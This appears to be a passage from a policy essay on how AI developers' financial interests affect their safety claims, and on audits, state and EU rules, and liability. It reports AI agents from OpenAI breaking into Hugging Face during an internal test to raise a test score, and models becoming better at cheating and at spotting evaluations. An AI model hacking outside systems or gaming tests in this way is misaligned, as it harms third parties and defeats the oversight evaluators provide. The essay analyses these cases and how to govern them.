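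Altman also signalled in September that OpenAI wouldn't go ahead with its own stock-market listing amid mounting safety risks. Giving up a chance to raise tens of billions of dollars would be an expensive way to signal concern about safety, but postponing a listing costs much less than cancelling it. A company can also postpone because its finances are disappointing and cite safety instead, and reports that autumn put OpenAI's revenue about $20 billion lower than earlier reports had.

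### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company manages the risks of more powerful models. In the first version, published in September 2023, the company promised to pause development if its models' capabilities grew faster than its ability to keep them safe. In February 2026 it replaced that promise with Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which are public goals that it grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

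The Tech Trenches blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares these dates with Anthropic's valuation, which was about $4 billion when the company made the pledge and $380 billion when it dropped the pledge. The blogger avoids claiming that one caused the other. The comparison adds little, because the valuation rose so fast that almost anything Anthropic did later happened at a higher valuation.

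The theory of costly signals offers a better criticism. A company gives up little by promising to pause while its models are weak, and the promise becomes a real sacrifice only when the company might have to stop. Anthropic withdrew the pledge as that moment approached, so the promise was weaker evidence of its priorities than it seemed in 2023. Kaplan's argument that one company's pause wouldn't stop the others may be right, but it applied just as much when Anthropic made the pledge.

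Amodei says February was also when Anthropic first had models of Mythos's class, which it then held back for months. So the company dropped an obligation to stop developing dangerous models at about the same time as it chose to delay selling one. Amodei defends the new policy as necessary flexibility. The policy is compatible with good intentions, but outsiders must now predict Anthropic's judgement in each new case, when its computing bills are rising and its rivals are close. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as confirming that Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, though it will admit outside evaluators on its own.

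### What happens when advisers admit a conflict

A developer can openly admit its financial interest, as Anthropic did at length in its S-1. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether such disclosure solves the problem. They asked students to guess the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Other students, who could examine the jar closely, advised them. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate and others when it was high.

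| Adviser's situation | Average value suggested |
|---|---|
| Paid for accurate guesses | $16.48 |
| Paid for high guesses, conflict hidden | $20.16 |
| Paid for high guesses, conflict disclosed | $24.16 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse. The researchers suggested that advisers felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned the guessers, and that some exaggerated more because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. The guessers did discount it, but not by enough, and they earned less than when advisers did not disclose the conflict.

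The risk of losing reputation and customers restrains a developer, but the experiment's advisers were anonymous students who had neither. Bryan Church and Xi Kuang found in a later experiment, published in 2009, that disclosure worked better when investors could pay to punish biased advisers. The difficulty of knowing how much to discount a claim probably does carry over to AI developers. A hospital that learns OpenAI profits from security sales still doesn't know whether to halve OpenAI's estimate of the danger or accept it unchanged.

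Medicine has better evidence on how a financial stake affects published research. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) analysed 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who had paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable results on effectiveness and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. If half of independently funded studies had favourable results, about 64% of sponsored ones would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed less often with their results.

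The sponsored studies were no worse than the others on the usual measures of quality, and they were somewhat better at concealing from participants and doctors who received which treatment. So the bias probably comes from choices those measures miss, such as comparing a drug with a weak alternative or publishing only the trials that went well. Some of the difference could also arise because companies test the products most likely to work.

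AI developers also decide which tests to run, which model to compare with the new one and which findings to publish, so a system card can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead. They probably have more freedom than drug companies, which must usually register trials in advance and satisfy a regulator before they can sell a drug. But discounting a developer's claims by 27% would be a mistake, because drug companies nearly always want their products to look effective, while a developer may want the danger to look large or small depending on the audience.

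### How much people believe

The American public was sceptical of AI companies even before the events of 2026. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center reported that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Pew used a large national sample of adults, but interviewed them in August 2024, before Mythos or any of the break-ins. It also asked only about responsible conduct, so the answers don't show whether people think companies exaggerate the danger or hide it.

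Forrester's *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity’s Cynicism Problem* describes how security professionals disagree about the reports in which OpenAI and Anthropic explain how criminals have abused their models. Forrester's analysts accept that these reports are marketing, since each one shows customers that the developer noticed the abuse and stopped it. But they warn that security teams who dismiss the reports lose information that only the developers have. A security team can allow for the marketing by using the details it can check, such as the attackers' techniques, and giving less weight to the developer's account of how well it responded.

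## Independent checks on developers' claims and who pays for them

A security team can't find out for itself how often a developer's filters fail, so it has to rely on an audit for claims like that. An audit is independent if the developer doesn't control the auditor and can't dismiss them for an unwelcome finding. Few current checks on frontier developers meet that standard, because the developer usually chooses the auditor, pays for the work or decides what the auditor may see.

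### Three claims and the access they require

A developer that says its model can break into company networks is describing the model without its safeguards. To check the claim, an auditor needs that version of the model, realistic targets, enough computing time for long attacks, and permission in advance to publish the result. AISI had most of these when it ran Zero Energy. An auditor who wants to know whether criminals already use this capability also needs the developer's records of misuse.

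A claim that the safeguards work requires a different test. The auditor needs the model exactly as each class of customer gets it, with the filters on, and permission to spend weeks trying to get past them. It needs many attempts, because a run of failures proves less than it seems to. If n independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still (with 95% confidence) be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

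which is roughly 3 divided by n. When Anthropic's ordinary safeguards blocked all 50 of Opus 5.5's attempts at attack exercises, the result was compatible with a success rate of almost 6%. An auditor would need about 3,000 straight failures to show that fewer than one attempt in a thousand succeeds. Even that would describe only the methods the auditor tried, and real attackers invent new ones. The auditor should also see a sample of the developer's vetting files, since a filter doesn't stop a criminal whom the developer has approved as a customer.

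Access to the model hardly helps an auditor check whether a defensive product makes customers safer. To compare breaches among customers and non-customers, the auditor needs records from both groups. Those organisations hold most of this information, but only the developer has the full list of customers. A cheaper test, which would measure only detection, is to hide known flaws in a program and count how many the product finds and how many false ones it reports.

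### What an honest auditor stands to lose

Suppose an auditor expects future work worth V from a developer, and a critical report would reduce its chance of getting that work by d. If it softens the report, there is a chance p that somebody exposes it, which would cost it K in fines and lost reputation. A purely self-interested auditor softens the report when

d·V > p·K

Suppose a developer's business is worth $5 million to an auditor, and an honest report carries a 50% chance of losing it. Softening the report carries a 20% chance of being caught, which would cost the auditor $10 million. The expected cost of honesty is then $2.5 million and that of dishonesty is $2 million, so the auditor softens the report. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself, which brings the chance of losing the business over an honest report close to zero. It could also repeat enough of the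 auditor's work to raise the chance of catching a softened report above 25%, or increase the auditor's loss if caught by threatening to take away its licence.

A rule that forbids developers to pay more for a favourable report does none of this, because this auditor wants next year's contract. The rule is still worth having because it prevents the crudest kind of bribe, but the American state laws described below rely on it as their main limit on payment.

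### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat's High Court had required factories likely to cause heavy pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory hired and paid the auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases. Under safeguards the court had added, the regulator recertified each audit team every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years running, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

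Everyone involved still thought the reports were unreliable, and the low price of audits may explain why. A proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, and some could get one for 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers picked about half of them at random and changed the rules for those factories in four ways:

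- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

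Near the end, the engineers also repeated some readings at factories under the old rules and found that 29% of audits there had falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, presumably because these looked less suspicious than much lower ones. Under the new rules, false reports of compliance were 80% less common. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

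Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far over the limit, so those factories had the most to fear from an honest report.

The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The researchers argue that the changes depend on one another. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even when somebody repeats the readings. If nobody repeats the readings, a factory can bribe its assigned auditor. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measurement will skip the measurements.

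Part of this carries over to AI. Gujarat's original safeguards look a lot like those in the new American laws, and they failed while factories chose and paid their own auditors. The AI equivalent of readings just below the limit would be a series of models that each fall just short of the developer's own danger threshold. Repeat checks might be easier in AI, because a second evaluator can run the same test on the same version of a model if the developer keeps it available.

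Other parts of the Gujarat scheme would work less well for AI. Gujarat's auditors used standard instruments, but there is no standard instrument for measuring how dangerous a model is. Two honest evaluators could disagree by chance, as AISI's small samples showed, so paying evaluators for agreement with a second test could penalise the better evaluator. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, whereas very few organisations can test a frontier model, so choosing evaluators at random matters less than preventing the developer from dismissing them.

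### Bond ratings before and after 1974

A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Moody's began charging borrowers instead of investors in 1970, and its competitor Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used the gap between the two dates to study how the choice of payer affected grades. They compared both agencies' grades for the same bonds, so a general change in bond quality couldn't explain any difference between them.

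When only Moody's charged borrowers, its grades were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its grades rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, because S&P could expect a larger fee or the borrower had more to gain from a better grade. The average rise was small, about a fifth of one rating category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the rise saved a borrower about 0.1 percentage points in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974.

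But a later study, *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), found that agencies paid by borrowers became better at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. Some of the higher grades may therefore have been better informed, possibly because borrowers are more willing to share financial information with an agency they pay. A developer who pays an evaluator might similarly give it more time and better access, both of which evaluators badly need.

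Charging the people who use the ratings doesn't remove the bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards what their investor clients wanted. The bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. In AI, a hospital group that has just spent a lot on a defensive product may not want to hear that the product doesn't work, and an evaluation paid for by a rival developer would obviously be biased.

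Evaluators paid by AI developers probably face a worse conflict of interest than rating agencies paid by borrowers did in the 1970s. *Credit Rating Inflation* (2025) makes the usual criticism that payment by borrowers distorts ratings to the extent that agencies don't fear for their reputation or expect penalties. Investors could eventually see which highly rated bonds had defaulted, but catastrophic cyberattacks are too rare to give evaluators a similar record. A rating agency with many clients could also afford to lose one, while an evaluator with only three or four could not.

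### The consulting ban after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of misleading accounts. In 2000 it had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. An auditor in that position risks losing both fees when it objects to the accounts.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The law bans a firm that audits a listed company from selling it most kinds of consulting, such as designing its financial computer systems or carrying out its internal audits. It allows some other work, including most tax advice, if the client's independent directors approve it first. Those directors also choose the auditor, in place of the managers whose work the auditor examines. A new oversight body decides which firms may audit listed companies, and investigates and fines those firms.

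But the company still pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, wanted Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress didn't.

It isn't clear how much the consulting ban improved audits. *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam, 2002) found no link between the size of non-audit fees and an auditor's willingness to warn that a client might fail. The ban may still be justified simply because it removed an obvious temptation to go easy on clients.

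For AI, a similar ban would stop an evaluator from helping a developer design its filters and then grading them. But people often learn to test safeguards by building them, so a strict ban could exclude many of the few qualified evaluators. It also wouldn't address the main conflict of interest in this debate, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell defences to the public, whereas Andersen sold consulting to the company it audited. Preventing AI developers from selling defences would require structural separation, a rule that forbids one company to run both businesses.

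### Who tests frontier models today

Developers can influence evaluators without paying them, because independent testing before release depends largely on whether developers grant access. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation group METR, told Axios in July 2026. He concluded that evaluators "have to stay on their good side".

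British taxpayers fund AISI, which has published both favourable and unfavourable results about named models. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. An executive order that President Trump signed in June set up a government review of new frontier models, but this review is also voluntary. Public funding removes the commercial conflict of interest but introduces political ones, because governments want their own AI companies to succeed and their intelligence agencies may want to use the models themselves.

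METR, a non-profit, has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free model access and computing credits from them. When it evaluated GPT-5 in August 2025, a condition of access was that OpenAI's legal and communications staff approve the report before publication. To its credit, METR disclosed this at the time, and said that it wasn't true of its other reports. Readers still can't know what the report would have contained if OpenAI's approval hadn't been required.

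Developers pay Irregular, a security company, to test how well their models can attack, so it has the same conflict of interest as the rating agencies. Sequoia Capital, which helped lead an $80 million investment in Irregular in 2025, has also invested in OpenAI. Several of the 2026 incidents involved Irregular's tests. When a test goes wrong, the contractor and the developer may each have reason to blame the other, or to agree on an account that suits both, so somebody else has to investigate. In August, METR investigated OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, using material that OpenAI supplied.

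| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access before release | Who decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | British taxpayers | The developer | AISI, within its agreements with developers |
| METR | Mostly donors, with free credits from developers | The developer | METR, though OpenAI had to approve its GPT-5 report |
| Irregular | The developers that hire it | The developer | Depends on the contract |

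Independent testing became harder during 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers had only days with a new model, where they used to have weeks. Many share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage cap, which makes a test with 3,000 attempts impractical. Models have also become better at cheating and at recognising when they are being tested.

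Good tests are expensive as well. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to make a popular cybersecurity test harder by requiring models to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. He told Axios that he would have to buy such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten of them would cost up to $1 million, before computing costs. One developer dismissed the problem, telling him that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

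Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that tests just before release come too late, because a dangerous model can do harm during training or internal testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. If he is right, an auditor needs to be present while the developer trains the model, which requires far more trust and access than evaluators normally get.

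### Illinois requires audits

In early July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. The requirement, part of a law called SB 315, starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to companies with revenue above $500 million. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the similar laws in California and New York do not require such audits.

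The developer hires and pays the auditor. Neither is allowed to have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. It isn't clear that the law covers an investor who owns part of both. These terms don't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient auditor the following year, so d stays high in the formula above.

The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid it to copy documents or take notes, and may require it to work on the premises. These are sensible precautions against theft, but they make the auditor's work hard to check later. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy with "appropriate redactions". The state's attorney general also gets a redacted copy.

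The auditor checks only whether the developer has complied with its duties under the law, mainly the duty to write a safety framework and follow it. The developer decides what to promise in that framework, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company had kept a weak promise, or that it had dropped an inconvenient one and published its reasons within 30 days.

The engrossed bill, a version printed before the final law, also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The ban could in principle cover a developer that exaggerates a danger as well as one that hides it. But a catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and a cyberattack counts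 only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Claims about criminals using a model to attack hospitals would usually fall outside this definition, as would any claim about how well Claude Security or Daybreak works.

The penalties are small, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue was about $128,000 a minute in the third quarter of 2026, so less than eight minutes of revenue would cover the maximum first penalty. A developer that skips the audit altogether faces the same maximum, which could be less than a thorough audit would cost. The harm to the developer's reputation from the attorney general's lawsuit would be more damaging than the fine.

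Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and safety researchers may have no experience of formal audits or be too close to the developers. The firm advises developers to start looking for auditors now. A state that wants independent auditors might have reason to search for them itself.

### California regulates the auditors

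California took the opposite approach on 9 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about auditors, neither of which requires a developer to hire one.

SB 813 requires a state agency to write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that developers don't have to engage such an organisation to operate in California, though a press release from the office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a landmark. An assessed company may pay the assessor at market rates, on the usual condition that the fee doesn't depend on the result. The assessor must report to the state every year on its methods and funding, but doesn't have to report what it found at each developer.

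An earlier version of the bill would have required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have made a favourable certificate very valuable, so developers would have been more tempted to shop around for one. Lawmakers dropped the presumption, along with a plan for a new commission on AI safety. Under the final law, an audit counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit.

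AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029 nobody may sell an audit of compliance with state law without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets out the independence rules, which are stricter than those in Illinois. Auditors may not:

- evaluate systems or controls that they helped to design;
- negotiate for a job with the client while they work on its audit;
- assign staff who held a relevant post at the client in the previous 12 months.

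An auditor that breaks the rules can be removed from the register. Its report must state what it couldn't examine, including any material gaps in access. This is useful because a client that withholds evidence can no longer count on a report that looks complete. But the client receives the report and doesn't have to publish it. An earlier version of the law would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them accept one as soon as the audit is over.

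Of the two states, only Illinois requires frontier developers to hire auditors, and unlike California, it has little control over the auditors. A developer audited in Illinois could choose a firm from California's register, but the register won't exist until a year after the first Illinois audits are due to begin.

### What Brussels can demand

The EU's AI Act relies on a public authority. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them for serious risks, including by attacking them as an adversary would. A voluntary code of practice also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer normally selects and pays these evaluators, so the code has the same weakness as the Illinois law.

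The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access to the model and its source code. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. Its power to appoint experts comes closest to the arrangement in Gujarat, because the developer can't choose the expert or refuse to rehire them. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $60 billion, the maximum would be $1.8 billion.

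| Law | Must a developer undergo an audit? | Who chooses and pays | Who sees the findings | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | The developer | The public and the state, with redactions | Up to $1 million for a first violation, then up to $3 million each |
| California SB 813 | No | The developer, if it wants an assessment | No duty to publish | The assessor can lose its designation |
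| California AB 1405 | No | The client | The client | The auditor can lose its registration |
| EU AI Act | Only if the Commission decides to evaluate its model | The Commission | The Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The Commission's legal power is strong, but by early December it had not gone beyond requesting information. It also has to draw on the same small pool of experts as everyone else. Its evaluations would cover a model's risks, but again not the performance of defensive products.

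### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, which the Associated Press described as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. It could bring in auditors before 2028, including at companies that had shown less interest in outside checks than Anthropic or OpenAI. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that disliked its auditor's conclusions could replace the auditor or abandon the arrangement.

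Earlier that month, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This arrangement addresses Hobbhahn's objection better than any of the laws does, because embedded evaluators can watch a model during training and don't have to start from nothing a few days before each release.

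Working closely with a developer can bias an evaluator. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors deeply involved in a client's affairs cannot stay impartial, however honest they are. The results from Gujarat suggest that the right incentives can overcome much of this bias. An embedded evaluator would need a contract that the developer can't end early, pay from somebody else, and the right to publish a warning without the developer's approval. Without those terms, embedding an evaluator would improve the advice the developer gets but give the public little more reason to believe its claims.

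### The objection that the industry wrote its own rules

OpenAI has endorsed using the framework shared by California, New York and Illinois as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Critics can reasonably be suspicious of a law that the regulated companies like, because a developer may support mild rules to head off strict ones, and an official-looking audit could help it sell defensive products to nervous customers.

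Auditors also have a stake in how their trade is regulated. The founder of BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, testified in favour of AB 1405, which will require AI auditors to register. Registration could keep out cheaper competitors, or it might just drive out bad auditors, as the bill's supporters intend.

Supporters can reply that a company that takes safety seriously would also want its rivals to be audited, so its support doesn't show that a law is weak. The backing also didn't come only from companies with something to sell to regulators. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation, supported both Californian bills, and according to a state Senate analysis, the non-profit Fathom was the source of SB 813. Illinois also went further than the shared framework by requiring audits.

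The terms of the laws are better evidence than the list of their supporters, and the terms on payment favour the developers. The Illinois law shows that this was avoidable, because it already charges each large developer a share of the state's costs of administering it. The state could collect the auditors' fees in the same way, choose the auditors itself and pay a second team to repeat some of their tests. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on one company with annual sales of $60 billion would raise $60 million a year, enough for many tests. Developers that want the public to trust their audits could ask Illinois to make these changes before the first audits begin in 2028.

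## Liability, separation and duties to supply defences

Liability, separation and duties to supply defences change what a developer earns from selling protection or loses when an attack succeeds. An audit can expose a false claim, but it doesn't change either amount. In the model of incentives set out earlier, the security side of a developer's business gains a·m·S − k·L a year, where a is its share of the extra security spending S, m is its profit margin and k is its share of the losses L. Liability raises k, keeping developers out of the security business sets a to zero, and making them supply defences at cost sets m to zero.

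### Break-ins by a developer's own agents

The case for liability is strongest when the intruder is the developer's own agent, because there is no customer to blame and the developer holds the records. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in September 2026 in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do, and that lawmakers should make this clear. They think that known methods of controlling agents from outside the model would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that companies have neglected them.

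An essay in Lawfare suggests that a company may neglect a precaution because it costs more than the claims it would prevent. Suppose a properly sealed test network costs $20 million a year and prevents an expected $50 million of damage to other people. A developer that pays for 10% of that damage would save only $5 million by building the network. It has a financial reason to build the network only if it pays for more than 40% of the damage.

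American law may not make the developer pay that much. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that if an employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would have to pay however carefully it had trained them. A model is not legally an employee, so Hugging Face would have to prove that OpenAI's staff were negligent. Weil doubts this would be easy, because OpenAI had trained its models not to do such things and had isolated the test, and it may have been reasonable to test a version with fewer safeguards.

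Narayanan and Kapoor are much more critical of OpenAI's precautions. Under ordinary negligence law, Hugging Face might win if they are right but lose if Weil is right. Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which a developer pays for the damage however careful it was. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with explosives or keep wild animals, because those activities stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care.

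Another option is to hold developers liable for their models as employers are for their employees. Weil gives the example of a nightclub, which must pay if its bouncer breaks a customer's arm at the door, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. OpenAI would probably have to pay for the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were pursuing the goal OpenAI had given them, a high test score. But it probably wouldn't have to pay if a model had pursued a goal that nobody intended. Developers would then owe least for the failures that many safety researchers fear most, which is a good reason to prefer strict liability.

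Criminal law fits break-ins by AI agents badly. The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who knowingly or intentionally enter a computer without permission. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of OpenAI's incident would read like a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (Johnson 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). But nobody at the company told the agents to break in. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer, replied that after several such incidents a developer can no longer say it didn't know what its agents might do.

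Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want to write a similar idea into law. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, announced in October 2026, would make a developer civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A developer that advertises its model's hacking skills would struggle to deny that it knew about them, so the bill might also discourage some of this advertising. Bills in Rhode Island and New York go further. According to Weil, they would hold a developer liable, however careful it had been, when its AI system does something for which a human would be liable and no user or intermediary was at fault.

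In November, the law firm Dickinson Wright wrote in *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) that no federal statute yet dealt with liability for AI agents. Plaintiffs are meanwhile testing older laws in court. A non-profit has sued OpenAI under California's computer access and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and Sam Altman personally. OpenAI is contesting the Californian suit, and points out that it published a report on the incident, slowed development and held back a model. Developers may also seek protection from Congress. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who’s legally responsible?* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a "liability exemption", which he opposed.

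Holding a developer liable for what its own agents do would give it a reason to run its tests more safely. But the break-ins disclosed so far seem to have done little damage compared with ordinary crime, so this liability raises k for only a small part of L.

### Agents that a customer runs in good faith

Responsibility is less clear when a business gives an agent a legitimate task and the agent breaks into somebody else's computer. Dickinson Wright reports that one large AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The customer accepted those terms, although the computer's owner did not, so the customer may have to compensate the owner without being able to recover the money from the developer.

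The European think tank interface suggests modelling liability for AI agents on Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the car can drive itself to a certain degree. This makes sense because a customer who can't see or correct what an agent is doing can do little to prevent damage. But the threshold is harder to set for agents, since the same agent may ask one customer to approve every step and work unsupervised for another.

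### Attackers who use a developer's model

Criminals would cause most of the losses that worry security buyers, and business leaders disagree about who should pay for them. *AI cyberattacks stir business leaders on who should shoulder the costs* (2026) reported on a Reuters conference in New York that December, held after AI-assisted hackers compromised more than 100 companies' websites within weeks. Steve Cahillane, who runs Kraft Heinz, wanted "a much heavier dose of responsibility" from the models' creators, but wasn't sure who should pay. Carol Tomé of UPS said she would feel very responsible for any harm to the data her company holds. Amin Vahdat, Google's infrastructure chief, compared the question to whether computer makers should be liable for harm people do with their machines.

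Vahdat's comparison suits a model that a criminal has downloaded. It is less convincing for a model that runs on the developer's servers, because the developer can watch for misuse and close the user's account, which a computer maker cannot do after a sale.

A victim who sues a developer must first show which model the attacker used. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its break-in without identifying the model, and learned which one it was only because OpenAI came forward. Criminals won't come forward, and the evidence that could identify their model may be in the developer's records. The victim must then show that the developer's model made a difference.

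Suppose an attack succeeds 10% of the time with the developer's model and 6% of the time with the best model that anybody can download. (The numbers are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 attempts with the developer's model, 100 succeed, but 60 would have succeeded anyway. The chance that the model made the difference for any one victim is

1 − p₀/p₁

where p₁ is the success rate with the developer's model and p₀ the rate with the free one. Here it is 40%. A court that asks whether the model more probably than not caused the break-in would turn away all 100 victims, although the model caused 40 of the break-ins. If the free model succeeded only 4% of the time, the chance would be 60%, and all 100 victims could win on this point.

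Under such a rule, the developer's liability disappears once free models become more than half as effective as its own. Given the measured lag of four to seven months, this could happen soon after a launch. Courts could avoid this sudden cutoff by awarding each victim 40% of the damage, but they would need a good estimate of p₀, and the two sides' experts would surely disagree about it.

The strongest objection to liability for misuse is that it would make developers turn away defenders. Eric Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, because they can get round the safeguards on hosted models or switch to open ones. If developers had to pay for every such failure, they would refuse more requests and reject more customers, probably starting with small organisations that are expensive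 to vet. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that restricting model releases burdens toolmakers and the public instead of criminals. A narrower rule might make developers pay only for failures they could reasonably have prevented, such as ignoring obvious signs of an attack in a customer's account.

Mint raised a different possibility, that developers might bear some liability when their agents identify flaws that attackers exploit before anyone has patched them. The newspaper thought this could encourage developers to spread their defences widely. But liability could also discourage them from looking for flaws, or lead them to send maintainers every unchecked finding at once to pass on the responsibility. Curl's maintainers already struggle to keep up with the reports they get.

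### Defective products and broken promises

A broader American bill, U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025), would treat AI systems as products. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025. It would make developers strictly liable for a product that, at the time of sale or distribution, was "unreasonably dangerous when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". The victim wouldn't need to have bought anything from the developer, but would have to prove that the defect caused the harm. The rule hardly fits an agent that escapes from an internal test, before any sale or distribution. The bill's rule on negligent design generally has the same limit.

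The bill is unusual because it could also affect what developers say and leave out about their products. It would allow a claim if a product didn't match a factual description or promise. For example, a hospital could sue over a security scanner that missed the kinds of flaws its maker had said it would catch. The bill would also forbid contract terms that unreasonably limit this liability, whereas sellers of security products now accept very little liability.

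Another clause covers designs that omit a reasonable, safer alternative. If a coding model could easily avoid writing a common flaw, a developer that left the flaw in and sold a separate tool to find it would risk liability. But developers would also be liable for inadequate warnings, and the clause on warnings includes no penalty for excessive ones, so it could encourage developers to exaggerate risks.

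Dickinson Wright notes that the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can already act against companies that overstate how safe or accurate their AI is. According to CFi.CN's *AI黑客攻击成本仅50美元 企业损失到底谁来赔* (2026), the EU's new product liability directive covers AI but mainly protects individuals, and gives companies limited help when they lose data they use professionally.

### Losses too large to insure

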